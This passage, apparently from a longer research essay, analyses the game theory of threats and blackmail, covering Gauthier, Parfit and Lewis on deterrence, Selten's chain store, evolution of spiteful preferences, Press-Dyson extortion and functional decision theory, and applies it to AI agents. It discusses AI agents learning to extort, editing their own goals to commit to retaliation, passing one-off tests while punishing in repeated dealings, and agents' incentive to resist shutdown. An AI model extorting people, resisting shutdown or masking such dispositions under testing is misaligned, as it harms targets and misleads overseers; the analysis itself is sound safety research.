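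Gauthier later weakened the view, so that an agent need not keep a disposition once it has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go worse. Parfit changes the example so that this exception doesn't apply. Suppose that my disposition to ignore threats once saved my life, so that on balance I have gained from it. On the revised view, I should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach and I could soon be free.

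Gauthier also argued that people do better if they believe it is rational to act on useful dispositions. A leader who believes this does not need drugs or hypnosis to form the intention to retaliate. Parfit grants that the belief may be useful but denies that its usefulness makes it true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, they would have a good reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false.

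### Promises and failed threats

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about deterrence, though not in the way Lewis and Parfit wanted. In *Assure and Threaten* he no longer thinks it rational to carry out an ordinary threat that has failed. But he still thinks it rational to drink the toxin, and to help a neighbour with his harvest after he has helped with yours, even if you are about to move to Florida and will never see him again.

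Under his new test, you should keep a commitment if your life will then go at least as well as it would have gone had you never made any such commitment. Otherwise you should do whatever is best from now on. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth $150 to you, and the seller hands it over before you pay. You would be better off still if you kept the money, but paying leaves you $50 ahead of where you would have been without the offer, so you should pay.

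A failed threat can't pass this test. If B refuses and A punishes, A ends up with −5, but it would have had 0 if it had never threatened. Threats differ from promises because you have to keep a promise after it has worked and the other side has done its part, but you have to carry out a threat only after it has failed. Gauthier, who defended deterrence more than once, writes that his earlier argument was mistaken. He now thinks that the threat's failure shows the agent that threatening was not to its advantage, and that an agent that carries out the threat anyway is ignoring this new information.

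Gauthier then accepts threats that are part of a policy. A firm may announce that it will retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a particular case retaliating may lose it money, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than it would have been without one, Gauthier thinks it rational to retaliate. In the game, suppose that A has collected 10 from each of ten targets and the eleventh refuses. Punishing leaves A with 95, and without the policy it would have had 0, so by Gauthier's test A should punish.

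Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed. If punishing the eleventh target meant losing 1,000, A would end up at −900 and the policy would have been a mistake. A rational agent would therefore not carry out such a threat and, knowing this beforehand, could not sincerely make it. Gauthier accepts that the agent may then suffer a serious misfortune that the threat would have prevented. He also suspects that even ordinary threat policies make sense only against people who are not fully rational, since the rational response to a habitual threatener may be to adopt a policy of resisting threats.

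In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Duncan MacIntosh judges theories by Gauthier's own criterion, which is how well a theory would serve an agent's desires if the agent obeyed it. He finds problems with the standard view and with both of Gauthier's views, and offers a replacement.

Gauthier, then, ended up close to his critics on the single apocalyptic threat, since none of them would have the state carry it out. Lewis and Parfit seem to me to be more persuasive on the remaining question of which acts should be called rational. But they agree with Gauthier that it can be rational to become a retaliator beforehand, so an agent that accepts everything Lewis says still has a reason to change itself into one that will retaliate, if it can.

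### What the commander would know

In Lewis's version of the paradox, the state can foresee that retaliation would serve no good purpose. He thinks that no real commander could know this, and that the paradox therefore has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States practised in his day. After a large attack, the commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would probably not know which way the winds were blowing, how many missiles the enemy had left or whether he still had a country to protect. A counterattack might destroy the remaining missiles or help to stop the war, but it might also provoke another strike.

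Lewis concludes that some sort of counterattack might well be right, and that the state needs to intend nothing more. Intending to retaliate only if it seems useful is frightening enough, because even the most limited strike on missile sites would destroy far more than the missiles. The enemy also can't be sure that an angry commander would stop there.

Lewis's argument limits what the single-crisis case can show about restraint. Suppose that punishing B would cause A a loss of 5 but might prevent a further loss of 10. If the chance of preventing it is above one half, A does better to punish, and by Schelling's definition A had issued a warning, not a threat. An agent that chooses act by act backs down only when it believes punishing would achieve too little to justify the loss. An agent trained never to carry out threats, and anyone checking its behaviour, would need a way to tell threats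 from warnings.

### Twenty towns

Staking your reputation also removes the paradox, as Lewis notes, because retaliation then achieves something. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that staking a reputation is harder than it looks. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor may open a rival shop. The competitors decide in turn, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

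| In each town | Store gets | Competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The obvious plan, starting a price war against the first few entrants to frighten off the rest, fails if the competitors reason backwards from the last town. In the twentieth town the store has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market, and the competitor will enter. The nineteenth competitor can work out that the twentieth will enter whatever happens, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the store will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 40 instead of the 100 it would earn if they all stayed out.

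Selten found the argument logically sound but said that he would not follow it himself. He preferred to fight entrants in the first 17 towns and share in the last three. If nobody enters the first 17, this plan earns the store 91. Even if ten competitors enter there and face a price war, it earns 41, more than the 40 from sharing in all 20 towns.

The same thing happens if agent A faces 20 targets and everyone knows that there are 20. The last target refuses because A gains nothing by punishing it, and all the others refuse too. If A chooses act by act, restraint is therefore its best choice throughout any series with a known end. This result depends on the strong assumption that all the players know each other's payoffs, know that everyone reasons perfectly, and know that everyone else knows this.

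### A small doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) relaxed that assumption by letting competitors suspect that the store might be one that fights every entrant. A slight suspicion is enough to make fighting worthwhile for an ordinary store, because each price war strengthens the suspicion.

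Suppose that in the game A has two targets left. Both believe there is a 1/5 chance that A is a born punisher, who always carries out threats, and a 4/5 chance that A is ordinary and cares only about its payoffs. A target pays if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 1/3.

If the first target refuses and A backs down, the last target knows that A is ordinary and refuses too. If an ordinary A always punished, the last target would learn nothing from punishment, so it would still put the chance that A is a born punisher at one in five and refuse. If an ordinary A never punished, a single punishment would prove that A is a born punisher and the last target would pay, so an ordinary A would gain by punishing. In equilibrium, an ordinary A punishes half the time.

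Out of ten agents like A, two are born punishers and eight are ordinary. Four of the ordinary ones punish, so six in ten punish, and two of those six are born punishers. A target that has just seen A punish therefore puts the chance that A is a born punisher at exactly 1/3, which leaves it indifferent between paying and refusing. If it pays half the time, punishing gains an ordinary A an average of 5 later, which equals the 5 it loses now. The first target faces a 60% chance of punishment, so it pays.

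For the threat to work, the suspicion has to reach 1/3 when one target is left and 1/9 when two are left, and each further target divides the threshold by three. If there are 20 targets and the suspicion is one in a thousand, the first 14 pay and only the last six might refuse. Adding more targets increases the number who are sure to pay, but the number who might refuse stays at six.

If a target refuses early in the series, an ordinary A in this position has good reason to carry out its threat. A restrained A would collect from the same 14 targets as long as nobody knew about its restraint. At the first refusal it would back down, show everyone that it was not an agent that likes punishing, and lose the remaining payments. If everyone knew about its restraint from the start, no target would suspect it of liking to punish, so none would pay. The next section discusses whether an agent can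 show others that it really does like punishing.

### A series without an end

Backward induction also needs a last target to start from. Suppose instead that there is always another target, and that A values a gain from the next one at δ times the same gain today. The discount factor δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next target. Suppose also that all targets pay as long as A has never backed down, and that after a single retreat every later target refuses.

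When a target unexpectedly refuses, backing down brings A 0 now and 0 for ever after. Punishing loses 5 now and keeps the later payments, which are worth 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ and so on, or 10δ/(1 − δ) in all. So punishing is better if

10δ/(1 − δ) > 5, which means δ > 1/3.

A therefore gains by carrying out the threat even with only a 40% chance of ever meeting another target. If δ is 0.9, punishing is worth 85 more than backing down.

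The threshold depends on the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Assumption changed | Punishing pays if δ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1/3 |
| Half of later targets still pay after a retreat | 1/2 |
| Half of all targets refuse whatever A does | 2/3 |
| Punishing loses A 30 instead of 5 | 3/4 |

If two thirds or more of all targets refuse regardless, no discount factor is high enough. The same limit applies to a threatener that binds itself once. The figures also hold for a defender who loses 10 to each taker it fails to deter.

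The assumption about retreats matters most. Suppose that all targets expect A to back down, and that they would dismiss any punishment as a mistake and go on expecting it to back down. Then punishing changes nobody's behaviour, A has no reason to do it, and the targets' expectation is correct. So an endless series of targets makes a profitable reputation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A also needs targets who can see how it treated earlier targets and who use that to predict how it will treat them.

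### Restraint under the three tests

A can easily back down in a single crisis and remain coherent. If it has an ordinary utility function, prefers backing down to punishing, and chooses act by act, it will back down. This doesn't require adding a correction term or leaving gaps in its preferences, as researchers did for the shutdown button. If anything, the intention to retaliate is hard to make coherent, since N's leaders can't hold it without going against their own judgement.

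Restraint is harder to produce in an endless series. With δ at 0.9, A gives up 85 by backing down, so it would back down only if it disliked punishing by more than 85. Such a dislike is simple to state and requires no false belief. It resembles the reward for waiting that Nayebi uses to make an agent defer.

In the single crisis, the convergent incentive reverses once a target refuses. Nearly any goal gives A a reason to commit to its threat before making the demand, if few enough targets refuse, but a reason to back down after a refusal. The incentive to avoid shutdown does not reverse this way, because an agent that wants to bring coffee has the same reason to avoid shutdown before and after somebody reaches for the button.

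The reversal disappears when A makes a series of threats that others can see. After one refusal A still has other demands to make, so its reputation is still useful. That gives it a reason to punish whether it wants coffee, titanium cubes or cured patients, just as it has a reason to resist shutdown. The pressure to punish is narrower, however, because backing down loses only what threats would have brought in, while shutdown stops an agent from achieving anything further. An agent that gets most of what it wants by trade may lose very little by backing down, and it may even gain if its partners prefer to deal with someone who doesn't punish.

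Nobody in this literature trained an agent, so its evidence on fragility is only theoretical. In a single crisis, better reasoning at the moment of decision supports restraint. But a more capable agent will probably also find more ways to bind itself to retaliate beforehand, which may undermine that restraint. To become willing to retaliate, N's leaders would need a re-education programme with an uncertain outcome. A system that could edit its own goals might make the same change quickly, and Kavka's argument gives it a reason to do so whenever the threat would probably work.

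The two situations also differ in what training would teach. A system trained on one-off conflicts will score better by backing down after a refusal, so it may look restrained without having any disposition against punishing. In a long series of visible dealings, the same system would score better by punishing. Its good behaviour in one-off tests is therefore weak evidence that it would show restraint in a series, since an ordinary consequentialist would pass those tests too.

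## Agents whose taste for punishing others can see

N's leaders would have to re-educate themselves before they could sincerely intend to retaliate. A principal who sends a delegate to make threats can instead pick one who already likes revenge. Suppose A is such a delegate. It passes on to its principal whatever it wins or loses in the game, and it also gets a private satisfaction worth 6 from punishing a refusal. Backing down is then worth 0 to A and punishing is worth −5 + 6 = 1, so A punishes. If the satisfaction were worth only 3, punishing would be worth −2 and A would back down.

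Whether the principal gains from this depends on what B can see. Assume that B takes A for an ordinary delegate unless B can see otherwise.

| A's tastes | B can see them | B can't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Likes punishing | B pays, principal gets +10 | B refuses, principal gets −5 |
| Doesn't like punishing | B refuses, principal gets 0 | B refuses, principal gets 0 |

Now suppose that B sees A's taste with probability p, and that a share q of targets refuse regardless. A threat succeeds only if the target sees the taste and isn't stubborn, so the principal gets on average

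10p(1 − q) − 5[1 − p(1 − q)] = 15p(1 − q) − 5.

This is positive if p(1 − q) is above 1/3. If no targets are stubborn, the taste is worth having when it shows more than one time in three. If half are stubborn, it has to show more than two times in three. An ordinary delegate must also be unable to fake the taste, or B would learn nothing from seeing it.

### Hidden tastes

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced indirect evolution, a method for studying the same question in whole populations. In their models, people inherit or copy preferences and act rationally on them, but the material payoffs of their actions determine which preferences spread. The delegate's private satisfaction of 6 would affect its choice but wouldn't count toward its material payoff. Selection on payoffs can also happen outside biology, for example if companies keep replacing their bargaining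 agents with copies of whichever agents bring in the most.

Suppose that all delegates make the demand, that nobody can see their tastes, and that targets know how common punishers are. If fewer than one in three delegates are punishers, targets refuse. Ordinary delegates then back down and get 0 while punishers lose 5, so ordinary delegates spread. If more than one in three are punishers, every target that isn't stubborn pays, and both kinds of delegate collect 10 from each of them. But punishers also lose 5 on each stubborn target, while ordinary delegates back down and lose nothing. So ordinary delegates spread here too, until punishers drop below one in three and targets stop paying either kind.

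The second half of this argument fails without stubborn targets. If every target gives in, punishers never have to punish, and selection can't remove their taste for punishing because they never act on it.

The best-known theorem on hidden preferences therefore doesn't rule out successful blackmail. Ely and Yilankaya, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, proved that if selection works on the payoffs of the actions people choose, overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the payoff game, where nobody could get more by changing only their own behaviour. It is an equilibrium for A to back down and B to refuse. It is also an equilibrium for A to punish refusals and B to pay, because B would do worse by refusing and A, who never meets a refusal, would gain nothing by backing down. Removing successful blackmail from this game takes a few stubborn targets.

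Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, asked whether people who care only about their own payoffs would withstand rivals with other tastes. They found that when tastes are hidden, self-interested people resist small invasions in essentially any standard environment, and in a large set of environments they take over from any starting point. The proof requires society to divide into a large number of groups.

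Suppose that selection in this game compares A with the average of the other agents in a population of N. Punishing loses A 5, but it also takes 30 from one of the others, which lowers their average by 30/(N − 1). That drop is more than 5 in a population of six or fewer, so punishing improves A's standing there even if nobody can see its tastes and no threat ever works. With only two agents, A pulls ahead by 25, so training two systems side by side and keeping the better scorer risks selecting for punishment. In a population of a thousand, the damage to B hardly changes the average, and punishing lowers A's standing by almost 5.

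The theorem also assumes that people meet at random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) kept preferences hidden but let people meet their own kind more often than chance would. The stable type then gives some weight to its own payoff and some to a moral concern, which is doing what would be right if everyone did the same. The more often like meets like, the more weight the moral concern gets. If everybody punished refusals and everybody refused, an agent that was A half the time and B half the time would lose an average of 17.5 per encounter, and a partly moral agent weighs that loss along with its own 5. Copies of one AI model that deal mostly with each other would be an extreme case of like meeting like.

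### Partly visible tastes

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who choose among a finite number of actions and may have any preferences. The chance that they see each other's preferences can be anywhere from zero to one. If everyone's preferences are visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of behaving would give people a higher payoff if they all adopted it.

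The reason is a trick known as the secret handshake. Suppose the members of a population refuse each other's demands and punish each other's refusals, which destroys 35 in every encounter. A few newcomers behave the same way, except that they recognize one another and don't fight among themselves. They do as well as anyone else against the original members and better against each other, so they spread.

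Visibility therefore undermines open conflict, but it does less against threats that always work. If agents play A and B equally often and every target pays, 10 changes hands in each encounter and the average payoff stays at 0, so by this measure universal blackmail is as efficient as making no threats.

Dekel and his co-authors also found that seeing the other side's preferences in full, even rarely, can upset an equilibrium in which any deviation makes the deviator worse off. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that all such equilibria survive if the signal of those preferences is almost uninformative, however often people receive it.

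### Why plain payoff-maximizers usually lose

When preferences are visible, agents that care only about their own payoff are themselves vulnerable. Ingela Alger gives a worked example in her survey, *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2022). Two people fish in the same lake, and each one's catch depends on both their efforts:

payoff = (10 − other's effort/2) × own effort − (own effort)².

Two fishers who care only about their own payoff each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose a spiteful fisher replaces one of them and chooses his effort to maximize his own payoff minus half of the other's. He fishes harder, at 4.52. The ordinary fisher can see that the lake will be emptier, so he cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher gets about 16.02, and the ordinary one gets about 15.

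The spiteful fisher would have lost 0.27 by overfishing if the ordinary fisher had stayed at 4, but he gets back 0.29 because the ordinary fisher cuts back. With a milder spite that subtracts only a fifth of the other's payoff, the loss is 0.04 and the gain 0.11. A small departure from the effort that maximizes your own payoff loses you very little, because the payoff is nearly flat there. But even a small change in your preferences changes the other person's effort, and you benefit in proportion to that change.

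*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a general version of this result. It covers games in which people choose from a continuous range and payoffs vary smoothly, and it adds a smooth distortion of varying size to each person's payoff. In almost every such game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the person who has it. If types that earn more always grow faster than types that earn less, the population won't settle on plain payoff-maximizing. The paper also shows that payoff-maximizing need not prevail when people see each other's preferences only imperfectly.

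The theorem doesn't directly cover the game with B, where the choices are all-or-nothing. In that game, a taste for punishing has no effect until it passes 5, at which point it changes the outcome. Smooth cases are more favourable to small distortions, so selection could build up a taste for hard bargaining gradually, whereas in the all-or-nothing game the taste would have to arise in one jump.

### Spite or kindness

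The theorem implies that some distortion is advantageous, but which one depends on how the other side responds when you do more. In the fishing example, more effort by one side makes effort less worthwhile for the other, and economists call such choices strategic substitutes. In teamwork, more effort by one side can make effort more worthwhile for the other, which makes the choices strategic complements.

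Bester and Güth, in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that selection can favour altruism or selfishness, depending on whether choices are complements or substitutes. They allowed only weights between 0 and 1 on the other person's payoff. In 2000 Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov also allowed negative weights and found that spite is stable wherever choices are substitutes. If k is the effect of the other's effort, which is −1/2 in the lake, the stable weight in this family of games is k/(2 − k).

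| | Lake (k = −1/2) | Teamwork (k = +1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −1/5 | +1/3 |
| Each gets, at that weight | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Each would get if both were selfish | 16 | 44.4 |

Spite spreads at the lake because each spiteful fisher gains at first, but once everyone is spiteful, they are all poorer than the selfish fishers were. In teamwork, the kind type spreads and everyone ends up richer. Possajennikov's working paper *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* confirms that both results need visible preferences, and that only selfishness is stable when preferences are hidden.

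*Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026) extends the analysis to groups of any size whose members copy the preferences of those who do better. The stable weight on others' payoffs is closer to zero in larger groups. In one case of the formula, with quadratic effort costs and strongly complementary efforts, people in pairs give the other's payoff a weight of 1/3, while people in groups of ten give each of the others only 1/11. The paper also finds that if one person's contribution can easily replace another's, the population can split into coexisting types with different social preferences. A market of bargaining agents could similarly end up with some that punish and some that don't.

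As with the lake, B gives way in the threat game when A is known to be tough. But spite works less well for A than a taste for carrying out threats. If A subtracts more than a sixth of B's payoff from its own, it will punish a refusal, since taking 30 from B is then worth more to it than the 5 it loses. It will also want to hurt B after B has paid, and if it can, B has no reason to pay. The profitable taste is for hurting only people who have refused. Güth (1995) argues in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* that people with a similar disposition, to answer harm with harm when the damage can no longer be prevented, can do better than people without it.

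Even a conditional taste for punishing can hurt A's principal. Suppose B is also a delegate and hates giving in so much that it would rather lose 30 than pay 10. A sensible threatener would see this and leave B alone. But a delegate who gets a satisfaction of 6 from punishing would make the demand because B will refuse. A's principal would then lose 5 and B's would lose 30, and neither would gain anything. A's principal needs a delegate who will punish a refusal but won't make a demand in order to be refused.

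An agent can also punish without having a taste for it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out that the classic models only allow agents that respond rationally to each other. If an agent can commit to an action whatever it believes about the other side, caring about the other's payoff is no longer the only stable strategy. They restore the older result by taking into account how complex a strategy is to learn and run. In a single game, a fixed action is simplest, so it wins. Across many different games, an agent would need a separate action for each, so a general preference becomes simpler. An AI trained on one kind of negotiation might therefore learn a narrow rule about punishing, which developers looking for a taste would miss, while one trained on hundreds of kinds might acquire something more like a taste.

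### Extortion that agents learn

Learning, like selection, can produce a punisher. An agent can learn to extort its opponent while the opponent is still learning how to respond.

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores. One of their strategies cooperates with the following probabilities:

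| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. The other player does best by always cooperating, which earns them 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. If both always cooperated, each would earn 3. A player who adjusts step by step towards a higher score is therefore led to accept the bad deal. Press and Dyson noted that a player who understands what is going on faces an ultimatum, and may prefer to defect until the extortioner relents.

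People do resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired volunteers with either extortionate or generous programs. The extortionate programs beat each of their human opponents. But the volunteers held back from full cooperation, which lowered the program's payoff more than their own, and the generous programs earned more overall.

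Extortioners also do badly against each other. Two players using the strategy above eventually both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again, so each gets 1. A lone player who always cooperates would earn 1.91 among them and would start to spread. Accordingly, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* that in reasonably large populations extortion helps cooperation get started but doesn't last. It persists in very small populations. It also does well when two separate populations adapt to each other. The population that changes more slowly then gains, because it is in effect committed and its opponent has to adjust first.

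In 2022 a learning algorithm found the same strategy unaided. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which each step was a whole episode of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The opponent updated its strategy between episodes, and the agent's reward was its total over the opponent's entire course of learning, so the agent could increase its reward by changing what the opponent learned. Against simple learners it arrived at Press and Dyson's extortion, which the researchers believed no earlier method had done. Two such agents trained against each other learned to cooperate.

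The learned behavior matches the calculation for the threat game. An agent learns to extort if its opponents give in, and stops if they can extort it too. However, both learning studies use a game in which players punish only by refusing to cooperate, which never lowers their own score in that round. An agent in the threat game immediately loses 5 when it punishes, so it would also have to learn to accept that loss.

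### Would selection wear restraint away?

A dislike of carrying out threats is a distortion of the kind that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel add to people's payoffs. When others can't see that an agent has this dislike, selection does little to remove it. If a failed threat has no later consequences, a restrained agent does exactly as well as an ordinary one, and better than a punisher whenever someone refuses a demand.

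Restraint comes under pressure when others can recognize a punisher. If one target in ten is stubborn, a recognized punisher brings in 8.5 per demand and a restrained agent brings in nothing. Companies that replaced their agents based on such results would soon have no restrained ones left. Firm values wouldn't protect a restrained agent, because replacing an agent doesn't require changing its mind. Critics of corrigibility mostly expect the agent to reason its way out of it, whereas here the agent could stay restrained and still be replaced.

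Two things can weaken the pressure. Selection can also favor targets known to refuse, because they lose less than those who give in, provided that threateners notice and leave them alone. Once two thirds of targets refuse, punishers no longer have an advantage. Developers can also stop rewarding agents for what they extract through threats. It is easier for one developer to promise this than for a whole market to stick to it, because a developer who keeps rewarding extraction gains the 8.5.

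Still, these theorems don't support the idea that selection pushes agents towards pure consequentialism and that restraint is unnatural because it departs from consequentialism. The punisher departs from it too, since it loses 5 and gains nothing each time it carries out a threat, yet it outcompetes the pure consequentialist when others can see its taste for punishing. At the lake the plain payoff-maximizer loses to a spiteful rival, and in teamwork it loses to a kind one. So if an agent's dealings are mostly joint projects, in which partners work harder for someone they trust, selection on payoffs could favour agents that are visibly reluctant to hurt people over both punishers and pure consequentialists.

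## Blackmail of a target whose answer can be predicted

In the earlier sections, the threatener knows at best what share of targets will refuse, and loses 5 on each refusal. If it could tell beforehand which targets would refuse, it could threaten only the rest. Programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so AI systems may meet such threateners regularly. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this as one reason for a new theory of choice, and one of its examples shows how a target could protect itself by being predictable.

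### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and publication would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter. Should the target pay?

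The answer depends on how the target chooses. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes three theories. Evidential decision theory picks the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects. Functional decision theory picks the output of your decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of the algorithm. The blackmailer's prediction also depends on the target's algorithm, because she has to work out what the algorithm will do.

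After receiving the letter, an evidential or causal agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail both. A functional agent refuses, because it compares what happens if its algorithm pays on receiving a letter with what happens if its algorithm refuses. If it pays, the blackmailer foresees that, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If it refuses, she foresees that too and never starts the program, since running it would lose her $1,000,000 and bring in nothing.

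Refusing can be the better rule even if the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Out of 10,000 refusers, she blackmails nine by mistake, and they lose $9,000,000 in total. If all 10,000 were payers, she would blackmail them all and they would lose $10,000,000, so refusing saves an average of $100 per person. If she makes this mistake with more than one refuser in a thousand, paying becomes the better rule and a functional agent pays.

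Causal and evidential agents can foresee all this before any letter arrives, so they would pay for a device that bound them to refuse, up to $1,000 against a perfect predictor and up to $100 against the fallible one. A functional agent doesn't need the device because it already refuses. It doesn't have to make itself into someone who ignores threats, as Parfit's islander did. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, a functional agent never has a reason to change itself in problems where only its behaviour affects the outcome.

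Evidential and causal agents choose differently in another of their examples, in which nobody makes a threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may write to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it is infested and she won't. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. But agents who pay have termites as often as agents who refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound. A causal agent refuses because paying can't remove termites, and a functional agent also refuses.

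### Acts and policies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You might well have escaped the blackmail if you had been known as a refuser, but "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" now that it has happened.

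Schwarz also questions whether functional agents do better. Among people who hold the letter, payers lose a little and refusers lose everything. Refusers do better only if you also count people who never got a letter. In the example above, Schwarz counts only the nine refusers who would each have saved $999,000 by paying, while Yudkowsky and Soares count all 10,000.

One defender of the theory replied that the person reading the letter could be a hypothetical version of you that the blackmailer considers when predicting your answer. If that version refuses, the real you never gets a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it.

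Much of the disagreement disappears once you separate the question of which act is best now that the letter has come from the question of which rule it would have been best to follow all along. Schwarz accepts the second as a sensible question for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better in a world like ours if they followed functional decision theory. Defenders of the theory can grant that the nine refusers lose by refusing. The remaining dispute is over which answer deserves to be called rational, much like the one between Gauthier and Lewis over retaliation. Schwarz groups functional decision theory with others that tell you to act as people who do well in your situation are disposed to act. Anyone trying to predict an AI system doesn't have to settle which answer is rational, but does need to know whether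 the system chooses acts or policies.

If Schwarz were designing the agent, he would need no new theory of choice. He would have it follow causal decision theory and give it enough pride, like the delegate who hates giving in, that refusing is its better option each time it is threatened.

Refusal also doesn't have to be certain. The mechanical blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to win $1,000, so she needs to succeed more than 999 times in 1,000. If a target pays with a probability of 99.8%, her expected gain is $998 and her expected loss is $2,000, so she does better to leave the target alone. If she blackmails that target by mistake, its average loss is about $3,000 instead of $1,000,000, which makes Schwarz's example much less troubling. The method works only if she can predict the odds but not the outcome of the draw. It also helps B less in the game from the first section, where A loses only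 5 by punishing, so B has to keep its chance of paying below one in three.

### The blackmailer's side

The mechanical blackmailer decides only whether to start the program. She can't stop it afterward, so she never has to decide whether to carry out her threat. The program binds her as the contract that A could sign would bind A. If she had to publish the information by hand after a refusal, she would be in A's position, about to lose a great deal and gain nothing.

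A causal agent would then back down because a later punishment can't physically cause a better past, as Yudkowsky explains in *Roko's Basilisk*. A functional agent would consider what follows if its algorithm publishes after a refusal, including the money from every target who had predicted it would publish.

*The Blackmail Equation*, an account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, analyzes this with the example of a baron who could reveal his affair with a countess. If he did, each of them would lose 100. The hush money is 10. The baron has four possible tactics.

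| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Baron gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silence | Reveals | Pay | 10 |
| Not a word | Silence | Silence | Refuse | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silence | Refuse | 0 |

The baron evaluates each tactic by assuming that the countess will know he has adopted it and treat it as fixed. He concludes that blackmail is best, and she pays. Since he never has to reveal anything, it doesn't matter how much the revelation would hurt him, and he could add a threat to burn down his own palace if she refused.

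The blackmailer's advantage comes from the order of reasoning, since his tactic responds to the countess's choice while she takes his tactic as given. One reader asked why the countess could not have committed beforehand never to pay. The next section covers agents who both try to commit themselves.

The size of the baron's own loss starts to matter as soon as he can misjudge her. Let e be the chance that a target he expects to pay refuses. He then earns 10(1 − e) − 100e, or 10 − 110e, which is positive only if e is below 1/11. For agent A, which loses 5 by punishing, a threat earns on average

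10(1 − e) − 5e = 10 − 15e.

This is the formula for a threatener that binds itself and threatens everyone, with e in place of q. A can do little about q, which describes the targets, but e also depends on how well A predicts, and A can improve that. Suppose that 90 out of 100 targets refuse every threat and the other ten would give in to a credible one.

| A's predictions | Targets it threatens | Pay | Refuse and get punished | A earns |
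|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, it threatens everyone | 100 | 10 | 90 | −350 |
| Wrong about 5% of targets | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 72.5 |
| Wrong about 1% of targets | 10.8 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 94.5 |
| Never wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, e is 32% even though A misjudges only 5% of targets, because so many targets are refusers. A still makes a profit. Without predictions, A's threats would stop being profitable once two thirds of targets refused. With predictions that are wrong about 5% of targets, they stay profitable until more than 97% refuse.

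Stubborn targets therefore protect everyone else less than the last section suggested, but they do protect themselves. In the second row, a refuser loses 1.5 on average and a payer loses 9.5, so a predictable target does better as a refuser.

The limit is much tighter when punishing the target also ruins the threatener. A mechanical blackmailer who mispredicts 0.09% of payers and 0.09% of refusers loses money overall once about 53% of targets refuse.

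### Conditional and unconditional restraint

A's best policy is to threaten the targets it expects to pay and leave the others alone. It then carries out a threat only when it has misjudged someone, so with perfect predictions it never punishes anyone. This is a kind of restraint, but A shows it only when the target would refuse and A knows it.

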